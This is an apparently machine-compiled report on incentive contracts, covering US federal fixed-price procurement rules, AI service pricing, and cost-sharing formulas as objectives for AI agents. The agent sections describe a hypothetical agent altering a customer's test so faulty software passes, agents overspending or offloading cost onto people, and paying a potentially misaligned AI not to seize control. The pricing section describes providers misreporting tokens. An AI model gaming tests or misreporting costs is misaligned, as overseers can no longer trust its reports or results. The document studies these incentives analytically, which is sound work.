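The earlier doubt about whether FPIF contracts need the agency head's approval comes mainly from the July text, which exempts FPI contracts whose incentives rest solely on factors other than cost. Wiley's *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026) repeats that exemption and predicts that agencies will use such contracts more often. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) makes the same prediction. Both analyses could suggest to readers that an FPI contract with a cost formula needs that approval.

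Other details of the text support the more natural reading, that FPIF contracts count as fixed-price. The drafters added a reminder about the agency head's approval to the rules for cost-reimbursement, level-of-effort, time-and-materials and letter contracts, but not to the rules for FPI contracts. Agencies also had to explain why they were using anything other than a "firm-fixed-price" contract, a requirement that covered every FPI contract. In June the drafters removed the word "firm", so an FPI contract now appears to count as fixed-price under that requirement.

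The exemption makes little sense if it divides FPI contracts into two groups, because the rules require every incentive contract to include a cost incentive or constraint, and an FPIF contract has a target cost by definition. A contract with incentives based only on other factors is more likely to be a firm-fixed-price contract with a bonus for early delivery or better performance, where the fixed price limits the buyer's cost. The exemption probably just confirms that adding such a bonus does not trigger the new approval.

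Even on this reading, an FPIF contract requires the head of the contracting office's parent organisation to sign a written finding that an incentive contract is in the government's interest. A cautious contracting officer might seek the agency head's approval anyway, or avoid the question by using a firm fixed price. If many choose a firm fixed price, the order will discourage the contracts that did well in the Pentagon's 2014 report.

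The final rule could settle the matter. On 18 September 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed putting the new policy into the regulation itself. According to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026), agencies would have to justify non-fixed-price contracts in writing and get the agency head's approval above the thresholds. That is closer to the original order than the July text is. Comments are due by 19 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). The proposal would also let agencies buy metered services such as cloud computing as firm-fixed-price purchases. A fixed rate per unit protects the buyer from increases in the supplier's costs, but the buyer still pays more if it needs more units than it expected.

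### The mandate that Congress repealed

Congress tried a similar policy for defence ten years earlier. According to Jenner & Block, the defence authorisation act for 2017 required a preference for fixed prices and special approval for large cost-type contracts. The Pentagon did not add this to its rules until 2019, with a threshold of $25 million, and Congress repealed it in the act for 2022. The rule was in force too briefly to show much about costs, since many major programmes take longer to finish.

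The 2026 policy covers the whole government, but its higher threshold for defence means the Pentagon needs special approval for fewer contracts than it did in 2019. The policy may still discourage bidders. Jenner & Block note that several large contractors have said they will no longer bid for fixed-price contracts on large, complex programmes, and that others will probably raise their bids to cover the risk. In the earlier bidding illustration, when σ is 10, a buyer using a fixed price would lose $3.3 million if one of three bidders dropped out, three times what it loses by not offering the best share.

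There is reasonable evidence for moving routine services away from full reimbursement. The case for preferring a firm fixed price to a shared overrun when costs are hard to predict is much weaker, because almost no study compares the two on similar work. The new policy is unlikely to fill that gap. The twice-yearly reports will include the number of non-fixed-price contracts that agencies approve and the reasons for them, but the order does not require agencies to report how costs turned out. Under a firm fixed price, the buyer usually has no audited final cost to report.

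## Who pays for extra computation when AI work is sold

When a company sells AI work, it and its customer may not know in advance how much computation a job will need. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, may repair a software fault at the first attempt or spend hours on approaches that fail. Sellers usually measure this computation in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that even simple problems can use many tokens, and that agents can forecast their own costs only well enough to roughly identify the expensive tasks. The pricing scheme determines who pays when a job needs more computation than expected.

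### Four ways to charge

The customer pays for extra computation under per-token billing. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its Claude Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. In the document's example, a one-hour coding session that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time.

A subscription with a usage limit charges a flat fee for an allowance. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, surveyed 75 AI offerings and found this arrangement in 16 of the 29 offerings from AI companies that publish prices. The seller bears the cost of heavier use until the allowance runs out, and the customer then waits for a new allowance or buys more. Fin, a customer-service agent, has an add-on from $99 a month that includes credits for its Operator assistant, with extra credits at 1 cent each (*Get the #1 AI Agent*). Such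 subscriptions reverse the order of an FPI contract, in which the buyer shares the overrun up to a point and the seller bears everything beyond it.

A customer can also cap what it spends. According to Gupta, OpenAI and Anthropic require customers who connect directly to their models to pay in advance, so a customer can't spend more than its balance unless it has turned on automatic top-ups. Like the funding limit in a cost-reimbursement contract, this cap may leave the customer with unfinished work.

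Finally, some sellers charge for each finished outcome. Fin charges 99 cents when its agent resolves a customer's problem and nothing when the agent fails, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month. The table applies the four schemes to Anthropic's coding session, assuming a cap of $1 and a price of 99 cents for a finished job.

| Pricing | Normal session | Session needing five times as much | Who pays for the extra |
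|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | $0.58 | $2.90 | Customer |
| Subscription, within the allowance | Nothing beyond the monthly fee | Nothing beyond the monthly fee | Seller |
| Per token, capped at $1 | $0.58 | $1, with the job unfinished | Customer, up to the cap |
| Per finished job | $0.99 | $0.99 | Seller |

When a buyer pays per outcome, the contractor's share of cost, s, is 1, so the seller has to cover the cost of its failures with the revenue from its successes. If each conversation cost Fin 30 cents to run and its agent resolved 60 percent of conversations, each paid outcome would cost Fin 50 cents.

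The customer still bears some risk, because the charge depends on the definition of an outcome. Fin counts a problem as resolved if the person says so, or leaves without asking for more help and stays silent for 24 hours. It therefore bills for someone who gives up in frustration, unless the agent detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Fin cancels the charge if the person later returns to the same conversation for more help. Gupta found outcome prices only in customer service, where both sides can observe whether a case is closed.

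### Why a longer run earns the seller more

Per-token billing resembles cost plus a percentage of cost because the seller makes a margin on every token. If a dollar's worth of tokens costs the seller 60 cents in computation, a job that uses $20 of tokens earns it $8 in profit, and a job that uses $40 earns it $16. The seller's profit rises by about 67 cents for each extra dollar it spends on computation, so s is about −0.67.

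The price of a token is fixed in advance, so a seller that finds a cheaper way to produce tokens keeps the saving. If the cost of producing a dollar's worth of tokens fell to 50 cents, a $20 job would earn the seller $10. By contrast, a contractor whose fee is a percentage of cost would earn less after such a saving. Per-token billing therefore gives the seller a strong incentive to lower the cost of each token but a weak incentive to use fewer tokens.

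Resellers come closer to the older arrangement. Pika's *Claude Opus 5* lists that Anthropic model at $5.25 per million tokens read and $26.25 per million written, 5 percent above Anthropic's own prices of $5 and $25 (Finout, 2026). If Pika pays Anthropic's list price, it earns $1 on a job that uses $20 of tokens and $2 on one that uses $40.

None of this shows that sellers deliberately waste tokens. Customers can choose a smaller model, limit the length of a run or change supplier, and extra computation may be worth buying. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) models a firm that sells a language model's services and rents its computers from a cloud company. Billing by use can lead the two firms to do more computation, such as hidden reasoning or generating several answers and showing the customer only one. The study combines this economic model with measurements from 106 programming tasks. Metered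 billing is better when the extra computation is worth its cost. Otherwise, a fixed service price can be better.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that payment per token can encourage wordiness, while a flat subscription fee can encourage a seller to settle for lower quality to save money.

### Misreported tokens

A seller that bills by the token could also charge for tokens the model never produced. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, modelled a provider that sees how a model generates its output and a user who sees only the text and the reported tokens. The provider delivers the text unchanged but can misreport how the model divided it into tokens. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"), the provider can report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge the user twice as much for the same word.

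If the cost of generating text is proportional to the number of tokens the model actually produces, the provider's profit rises with every extra token it reports. Competition may make the problem worse, because a dishonest provider could advertise a price 20 percent below its rival's, report 25 percent more tokens and earn the same amount per answer while attracting more customers.

One remedy is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that users can challenge implausible divisions of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the plausible division with the most tokens is computationally hard in general, but a simple shortcut still worked well enough to be profitable. On 600 prompts, it let a provider using a small Llama model overcharge by up to 11.2 percent when the settings allowed the model to pick unusual tokens, but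 only 0.28 percent under the strictest settings tested. The risk therefore depends heavily on the provider's settings. The experiment does not show that any provider has overcharged this way.

Charging by the character removes the provider's incentive to misreport tokens, because "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that, if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its parts, this incentive disappears only if the price depends on the characters alone. A provider can keep its average margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $20 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, it would charge $5 per million characters. Its margin would vary between answers, and it would lose money on some, particularly in languages other than English.

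But charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its model write more, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't help when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the customer can't count the characters.

### Paying for quality

If the customer pays for good results instead of tokens, the seller has no reason to pad the answer, but it may secretly use a cheaper model. Several papers study how payment could discourage this. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024), the customer pays according to the measured quality of each answer, without knowing exactly what the seller's models cost to run. The best contract has the same structure as a statistical test of whether the seller used the better model. In an experiment on conversation, among schemes that never pay less for a better answer, the best one paid nothing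 for poor answers, a fixed amount for ordinary ones and extra for exceptional ones.

Measuring quality costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that let the customer make a cheap check and then decide whether to pay for a thorough one. In its model, the customer can refuse to pay for bad work but can't charge the seller for it. Suppose a better AI model costs the seller $1 more and is worth $2 more to the customer, but only a $1 inspection can reveal which AI model the seller used. The customer must then pay $1 for the inspection and $1 to cover the seller's extra cost, so it gains nothing, even though the better AI model would create $1 of net value without the inspection. Finding the best contract is computationally hard in general, but becomes manageable when the seller has only a few AI models or when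 the two checks are independent.

*Teaming Up with AI* gives an example in which the cheap check is the length of the answer. The buyer pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it further. If the answer is short, the buyer inspects it and pays 47 cents if the result is favourable.

Paying for each success may not lead the seller to use its better model if the customer leaves after the first one. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a seller that chooses between a good model and a cheap one for a series of pass-or-fail attempts. If the customer stops at the first success, the seller receives one payment whichever model it uses. It will prefer the cheap model if the good model's cost is higher by a larger proportion than its success rate. In data on two Claude models, the better one succeeded 61 percent of the time and the cheaper one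 50 percent, but the better one cost 3.4 times as much. The cheaper model's average cost per success was therefore a little over a third of the better model's.

The harm this does to the customer depends on the cost of a failed attempt. The cheaper model needs two attempts on average and the better one 1.6. That difference may not matter for a draft that the customer can test instantly, but it matters more if an engineer takes an hour to discover each failure. Velasevic and colleagues propose tying the payment to a running statistical comparison of how likely the results would be under each model. This gives the seller a reason to use the better model whenever the customer might leave, but the customer must be ready to pay more when the better model is expensive or the two are hard to tell apart.

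Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, come closest to the linear contracts of the earlier theory. Their seller chooses both a model and the number of tokens to spend, and receives a fixed share of the value of the output. Quality rises with tokens but levels off:

quality = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the best quality the model can reach, and k measures how quickly quality approaches M. Each model has a minimum share of the value below which the seller would spend no tokens. If the seller has only one model worth using, the best share for the customer to offer is the square root of that minimum. With a minimum of 4 percent, the best share is 20 percent, and the seller then spends enough tokens to reach 80 percent of the model's best quality. A seller that kept the whole value would spend enough to reach 96 percent.

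When the seller can choose between two language models, a slightly larger share can make it switch to the stronger one, so the customer may do better by offering just enough to cause the switch. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their contract model to six pairs of openly available language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simulated customers and sellers that learned by trial and error ended up with contracts close to the predicted ones. The contract model assumes that the customer can measure quality, that the seller's costs are known and that the tasks are all similar, so it suits a stream of routine questions better than an unusual repair.

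*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulates this kind of share for software work, with a fee of 20 percent of the value of each verified repair. It reports the AI provider's revenue before computing costs, so its figures don't show whether a provider would profit from the change.

These contracts divide the value of the work between the buyer and seller or tie payment to its quality. The seller still pays for all of the computation, so s remains 1. None of the contracts sets a target cost and has the buyer and seller share the difference between that target and the actual cost.

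### A $20 repair with a shared overrun

Suppose a customer hires a firm that will use an AI agent to repair a fault in the customer's software. They sign an FPIF contract with a target cost of $20, a target fee of $4, a ceiling price of $26 and a 50/50 share. The table compares this contract with cost plus 20 percent and with a fixed price of $24. All three would charge $24 if the repair cost $20.

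| Cost of the repair | Customer pays, shared cost | Seller's profit, shared cost | Seller's profit, cost plus 20 percent | Seller's profit, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $22 | $6 | $3.20 | $8 |
| $20 | $24 | $4 | $4.00 | $4 |
| $24 | $26 | $2 | $4.80 | nil |
| $26 | $26 | nil | $5.20 | loss of $2 |
| $30 | $26 | loss of $4 | $6.00 | loss of $6 |

The point of total assumption is $24. Another attempt that costs $1 reduces the seller's profit by 50 cents before that point and by the full $1 after it. Under a contract that pays cost plus 20 percent, the same attempt would add 20 cents to the seller's profit, even if it had little chance of success.

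The contract works badly for single repairs if their costs vary widely. Suppose half of them cost $10 and the other half $30. The seller earns $9 on each cheap repair and loses $4 on each expensive one, for an average profit of $2.50. This is $1.50 below the $4 target fee because of the ceiling, even though the average cost is exactly on target. If the parties instead set one target of $2,000 for a batch of 100 repairs, with a fee of $400 and a ceiling of $2,600, the cheap and expensive repairs would largely cancel out and the seller would earn an average of about $4 per repair. Since agents' costs are so hard to predict, sharing costs across a batch seems more practical.

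### What the customer would have to audit

Under the shared-cost contract, the customer must check the cost of the work, starting with the number of tokens and the model that produced them. Software could do some of this. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that accumulates evidence of misreporting answer by answer and flags a provider once that evidence passes a threshold. An honest provider is rarely flagged, because the evidence against it does not grow on average.

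The cost of each token is harder to check. If the seller runs its own model, its list price includes its margin. Suppose it records tokens at list price but spends only 50 cents on computation for each dollar recorded. Below the point of total assumption, the customer pays 50 cents of each extra dollar recorded, which covers the seller's spending, so the seller loses nothing by wasting tokens. If its computation cost less, it would profit from the waste. To prevent this, the contract would have to use the actual cost of computation, which sellers have good reason to keep secret.

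A firm that buys tokens from another company can at least show its invoices, although the customer would also need to see any volume discount. The firm and the customer would need a rule for dividing shared costs, such as the cost of storing material that the model reuses for several customers. In Anthropic's coding example, reusing 40,000 stored tokens cuts the bill from 58 to 43 cents. The customer would also have to check whether failed attempts, and any hours engineers spent reviewing the work, were part of its own repair.

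*TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for contracts and payments in AI services, notes that token counts can prove how much a customer used but not whether the answer was correct. Even with a perfect count, the customer would still need tests of the repaired software, and the contract would have to specify which tests to use.

These checks could easily cost more than they save on a $20 job. If an accountant charges $60 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $15, but finding $4 of false charges below the ceiling would save the customer only $2. Keeping records automatically and auditing a whole batch of jobs at once would make the arrangement much cheaper.

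### No published deal

There appears to be no published example of a contract for AI work with a target cost and a shared overrun. None of the seven forms of pricing in Gupta's survey has these terms, and the contract papers analyse models and experiments, not signed deals of this kind. Private deals may exist, since 23 of the survey's 52 offerings from AI companies have no published prices, and large customers often negotiate their own terms.

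The absence isn't surprising. Artola Velasco and colleagues observe that AI providers generally set the pricing scheme themselves, which leaves the customer little influence over it. A provider that can sell tokens at a margin has little reason to open its accounts and accept half of an overrun. The more likely sellers are firms that buy tokens from others and do many repairs, because they have invoices to show and enough past jobs to estimate a target cost. But such a firm could also offer a fixed price per repair and spread the risk over all its customers, which would remove the need for an audit.

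## Whether target, ceiling and shared overrun describe a bounded AI task

In the shared-cost contract for a $20 repair, the seller is a firm with its own money at stake. The AI agent that does the work has no stake in the contract unless someone gives it one. A developer could train or instruct the agent to maximise the profit the contract would pay, which makes the contract's formula the agent's objective. Ideally, the agent would then finish the job, stop, and use no more computation than the job warranted. No published proposal appears to use an incentive contract this way, so the case for it has to combine contract theory with research on limiting AI agents. The worked examples below are inferences, not reported results.

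The argument has four premises:

1. The task has a finish, and someone can tell when the agent has reached it.
2. The buyer can measure everything the agent uses.
3. The agent's reward falls in proportion to any overrun.
4. A ceiling ends the buyer's exposure to further cost.

### How the reward changes with cost

The table uses the terms of the earlier repair: a target cost of $20, a target fee of $4, a 50/50 share and, for the FPI contract, a ceiling price of $26. The CPIF fee can vary between $2 and $6. The last row describes a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. The middle columns show how much reward the agent loses for each extra dollar of cost.

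| Agent's objective | Cost below $16 | $16 to $24 | Above $24 | What ends the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | 50 cents | 50 cents | $1 | Finishing the job |
| CPIF | Nil | 50 cents | Nil | Finishing the job |
| Fixed fee of $4 | Nil | Nil | Nil | Finishing the job |
| Fixed fee of $4, hard limit of $26 | Nil | Nil | Nil | Finishing the job, or a halt at $26 |
| Satisficer | Nil | Nil | Nil | Completing a plan that was good enough |

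An FPI contract gives the agent a reason to look for savings well below the target cost. The agent earns $4 if it finishes at the target of $20, and $9 if it finishes for $10. Some of those savings would be welcome, but suppose the agent could instead spend 10 cents altering the customer's test so that the faulty software passes. If nobody notices, it earns $13.95 under the FPI formula, which is $9.95 more than it would earn from an honest repair at the target cost.

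A maximum fee comes closer to giving the agent a point at which to stop. Under the CPIF contract, the reward stops rising at $6, when the cost has fallen to $16, so altering the test gains the agent only $2. A fixed fee removes that gain, but an agent could still cheat to be sure of its fee if an honest repair might fail.

The ceiling price works badly as part of an agent's objective. It protects a customer because the seller must pay for everything above it, but an AI agent normally has no money, so whoever runs the agent still pays for the extra tokens and the ceiling changes only the agent's score. If the agent is also required to finish, the ceiling makes shortcuts more attractive. With $10 of work left, a shortcut that avoids the work is worth $5 to the agent below the point of total assumption and $10 above it.

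A hard limit ends the exposure because software outside the agent halts the work at $26, regardless of the agent's objective. The customer may then have an unfinished repair, as it might at the funding limit of a cost-reimbursement contract. The funding limit is therefore the better model for bounding an AI's spending, and the ceiling price is useful only against the firm that owns the AI.

### Tasks with a finish

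*Task (AI goal)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, in limited time and with limited effort. Repairing a software fault is a task in this sense if the customer has chosen the tests the repaired software must pass. Making as many paperclips as possible is not, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

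In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed how to build a general AI around such goals. The AI would pursue short-term goals chosen by its users instead of making its own long-term strategic plans. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, this might be safer because the AI could question its users before and during the work, and because its developers could limit its powers to those the task required. A critic in the article's discussion objected that people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The objection applies to contracts too, since someone must still define where each task ends when a large project is divided into bounded tasks.

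In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI has to resemble a single mind that pursues a utility function, and proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. A service that translates a document or repairs a fault has a natural end, so the first premise fits such a service better than an agent with an open-ended mission.

Even a clear finish doesn't ensure that an agent will stop there. Arbital illustrates this with Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick earns 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. A few buckets seem enough to earn the maximum of 1, but the broomstick can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. One more bucket always makes success slightly more likely,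 so a broomstick that maximises its expected reward keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

A maximum fee has the same weakness, because it limits what the agent can earn but not how much the agent will spend to make sure of earning it.

### When another step is not worth its cost

The best argument for a shared cost is that it gives such an agent a reason to stop. Suppose an agent earns $4 if a job succeeds and loses half of whatever it spends, whether or not the job succeeds. A step that costs 10 cents lowers its reward by 5 cents. The agent should take the step only if the higher chance of success is worth at least that much:

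smallest worthwhile gain in the chance of success = s × cost of the step / fee

With these numbers the gain is 0.05/4, or 1.25 percentage points. The next table assumes that each 10-cent step halves the remaining chance of failure, so the first step raises the chance of success to 50 percent and the second to 75 percent.

| Agent's share of cost (s) | Smallest worthwhile gain | Steps taken | Total cost | Chance of success |
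|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.125 points | 9 | $0.90 | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 points | 7 | $0.70 | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 points | 6 | $0.60 | 98.4% |
| 1 | 2.5 points | 5 | $0.50 | 96.9% |

The exact share matters little on this job. With a share of zero, the agent never stops. With a share of 0.05, it stops after nine steps, and raising the share to 0.5 saves only three steps.

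Sharing also has an advantage over satisficing. Arbital suggests a broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected reward of at least 0.95. It could fill the cauldron sensibly and stop, but it could just as well flood the workshop, since that plan also passes the threshold. In the table's example, a satisficer with a 95 percent threshold would accept either a five-step plan or a 500-step plan, while an agent that bears part of the cost would reject the 500-step plan.

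The example leaves out the target cost, and adding one causes a problem. An agent that earns $4 for success and loses half of what it spends won't start a $20 repair, because it would lose $10 to earn $4. If the target cost is $20, the designer has to add $10 to bring the reward at that cost back to $4. If the agent gets the $10 whether or not it succeeds, it does better by taking the money and doing nothing. If it gets the $10 only when it succeeds, success is worth $14, and the smallest worthwhile gain in the chance of success falls from 1.25 to about 0.36 percentage points.

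A higher target therefore makes the agent more persistent. With a target of $30, success would be worth $19 and the agent would take a 10-cent step for a gain of 0.26 points. The target in an agent's objective mainly determines which jobs the agent attempts and how long it keeps trying.

### Charging for resources or limiting them

Computer scientists often deal with scarce resources by setting a limit. In a constrained decision process, an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a set amount. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) uses a stricter version for agents that answer questions with tools such as web search. Each successful tool call uses one unit of a tool budget, and the text the agent writes uses up a token budget. The agent aims to answer as accurately as possible without ever exceeding either. It gains nothing by leaving part of its budget unspent,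 whereas it would under a cost-sharing formula.

On a single job, a spending limit and a share can have the same result. A limit of 60 cents would stop the agent in the table after six steps, as a 50 percent share does. On a harder job, where each step removes only a fifth of the remaining chance of failure, the limit still stops the agent after six steps, with a 74 percent chance of success, but the agent with a 50 percent share takes 13 steps, spends $1.30 and reaches nearly 95 percent. Sharing lets the agent spend more where spending helps more, which is useful when jobs differ and nobody knows in advance which ones are hard.

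But sharing works only if the agent can judge how much a step will help. An agent that wrongly expects each step to add 2 percentage points will continue indefinitely. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000. A share of the cost would have stopped the agents only if they had recognised that their messages were achieving nothing, whereas a hard limit would have stopped them regardless.

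The Agent Contract that Ye and Tan propose has seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the tools the agent may use, the resources, the time, the tests of success and the conditions that end the contract. Software monitors the agent's resource use and halts the agent when any budget runs out. This resembles the funding limit much more than it resembles an FPI contract, and there is no cost sharing.

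The software cannot enforce a token budget exactly, because the token count for each model call is available only after the call ends. In one experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. A buyer with an absolute limit would have to set the agent's budget below that limit.

### Experiments with budgets

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Under the contract, the agents had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and could see how much of each they had used. Without the contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

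| | No contract | Agent Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 |
| Tokens per solved problem | About 58,000 | About 6,500 |

The contract reduced token use by 90 percent. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of a few percentage points. The token limit probably had little to do with the reduction, since the agents under contract used on average only 7 percent of their allowance. The lower limit on rounds and the information about the budget are more likely causes, but the experiment changed both at once.

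*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) focuses on keeping the agent informed about its budget. At every step, its Budget Tracker shows how much of each tool budget the agent has used and how much remains, so that the agent can adapt its strategy without further training. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight token budget stated in their instructions, so this information seems useful in addition to a hard limit, but not as a replacement for one.

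Tight limits can also reduce success. Ye and Tan found that an agent with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70 percent of 50 logic puzzles, while one with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86 percent. The 30-second agent ran out of time on 26 percent of the puzzles, which would account for most of its failures.

None of these experiments gave the agent a reward that fell with cost, so they show the effects of limits and information but not what sharing overruns would add. Sharing requires the agent to forecast the value of further work, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ability in *BAGEN*. They let five models work without a budget on a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model to estimate a range for the resources it still needed, or to declare the job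 impossible.

All five models were too optimistic on all four tasks, underestimating the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that the job was feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the run. An agent relying on such forecasts would stop too late even if it applied the stopping rule correctly.

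The results also suggest that records of similar jobs would be a better basis for a target cost than an agent's own forecast. On software repairs, the ranges given by the best forecaster, GPT-5.2 Instant, contained the true figure only 44 percent of the time, and the worst model's did so 6.5 percent of the time. A target based on the agent's forecast would usually be too low, so the agent would appear to overrun even when it worked efficiently. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether a job was feasible.

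Even poor forecasts can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping work the first time a model labeled a job impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved forecasts of feasibility more than forecasts of ranges. On the box-pushing puzzle, a small model's accuracy in judging feasibility rose from about 26 percent to about 90 percent. After further training, its ranges contained the true figure 47 percent of the time, up from 10.5 percent. Little of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Every forecast came from a replay of an unlimited run, so the study doesn't show how agents would behave with a real budget. Models newer than the five tested may also forecast better.

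### Resources that nobody counts

In Weitzman's model, a contractor can reduce its audited cost by using resources that the audit leaves out. A firm does this sparingly because it still bears the expense of unmeasured resources, such as its managers' time. An AI agent's objective deducts only for the resources it counts, so the agent has no reason to conserve the rest.

Suppose the formula includes token costs but not the customer's time. The agent can work out a detail for 20 cents of tokens or ask one of the customer's engineers, who needs three minutes to answer. At $60 an hour, those three minutes cost the customer $3. With a 50 percent share, the agent gains 10 cents by asking, and the customer loses $2.90 after saving 10 cents on tokens.

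Penalizing the agent for asking questions would fix this example but discourage questions that prevent mistakes. Arbital lists the ability to check with users as one of the safety advantages of task-directed AI. The penalty weakens that advantage, and its right size depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do.

Listing more kinds of resources also helps. Lin and colleagues distinguish the tokens an agent generates from the resources its actions commit in the outside world. Their warehouse agent has separate budgets for money, weeks and storage space, which interact because holding more stock can raise revenue but fills the warehouse. Ye and Tan suggest budgets for tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money. Separate limits avoid having to set an exchange rate between a week's delay and a dollar, which cost sharing requires because it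 combines them into a single sum for X.

Cost is harder to count when agents delegate work. If a lead agent's cost excludes the tokens used by the agents it directs, it can cut its measured cost to almost nothing by passing on all the work. Ye and Tan prevent this by requiring that the subordinate agents' budgets add up to no more than the lead agent's budget. This rule held in all 50 trials of a three-agent research task. The equivalent in the cost formula would be to charge the lead agent for everything its subordinates spend.

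However, no list will include everything. An agent told to minimise computing costs has no reason to protect the customer's files, reputation or electricity supply unless damage to them reduces its reward.

### Reasons for a share below 1

Two of the main reasons for sharing cost with a contractor are to reduce its risk premium and its information rent. Neither applies to an agent that only maximises its expected reward. Such an agent is indifferent to risk in that reward, so it needs no insurance, and because the reward is only a number in a program, a generous one costs the buyer nothing.

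Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing an AI's reward with writing a contract. Like Carroll, they note that if an agent is indifferent to risk and has enough wealth, the principal should sell it the project outright, which sets s to 1.

For an AI, they interpret this sale as giving it the true human utility function. A system that labels photographs for a social network might then gain or lose from advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as from the accuracy of its labels. This objective is much more ambitious than a target cost for one repair, but it would include many of the harms that a narrow formula misses.

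The share loses its usual meaning in an agent's objective because only the ratio of the fee to the share affects the agent's choices. An agent that earns $4 for success and loses 50 cents per dollar spent makes the same choices as one that earns $8 and loses the whole dollar, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. If the customer pays for all the computation and values a successful repair at $30, the ratio should be 30 to 1. The agent would then take a 10-cent step whenever it raised the chance of success by at least a third of a percentage point. A shared overrun is therefore useful because it puts a price on resources, and splitting it in half has no special significance.

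One reason for weak incentives in procurement also applies to AI tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of multiple tasks to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but they can reward it far less reliably for helping other traffic flow, so they may need to weaken the reward for speed to keep it from overwhelming the other. Similarly, a designer with only a rough measure of software quality should charge an agent less for computation than it costs.

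The insurance argument could also apply if AIs received real payments and disliked risk. To prevent rebellion, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility for resources. Such AIs would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned AI that didn't mind risk and saw a 50 percent chance of seizing control of everything would demand an enormous payment to cooperate. With the risk aversion in Forethought's main example, the same AI would accept a 51 percent chance of about $394.

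Forethought prefers to assume constant absolute risk aversion, as the simple model of risk and effort does. Its main example corresponds to an r of 0.01 per dollar. Putting that value into the earlier formula for the risk premium shows where cost sharing would help, though this is an inference and not part of Forethought's argument.

| Standard deviation of cost | Premium at s = 1 | Premium at s = 0.5 | Premium at s = 0.1 |
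|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.50 | $0.13 | $0.005 |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $50 |

A buyer could ignore a premium of 50 cents on a small repair but not one of $5,000 on a large project. Forethought also considers an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse and could still be induced to cooperate for about $4 million. For that AI, the premium on the large project would be only 50 cents at a full share.

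An AI that lived on its wages would also lack the wealth to cover a large loss, and being able to cover one is among the conditions for selling it the project. So cost sharing makes more economic sense for an AI that earns and keeps money than for one whose reward exists only during training. A buyer could also deal with the risk by changing how it pays the AI. Forethought points out that hedge funds already structure traders' pay so that cautious people take more risk with the fund's money, and suggests doing the same for AIs.

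### What a cost formula leaves permitted

A contract formula changes how much the agent gains from each action but doesn't forbid any action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it ignores the vase.

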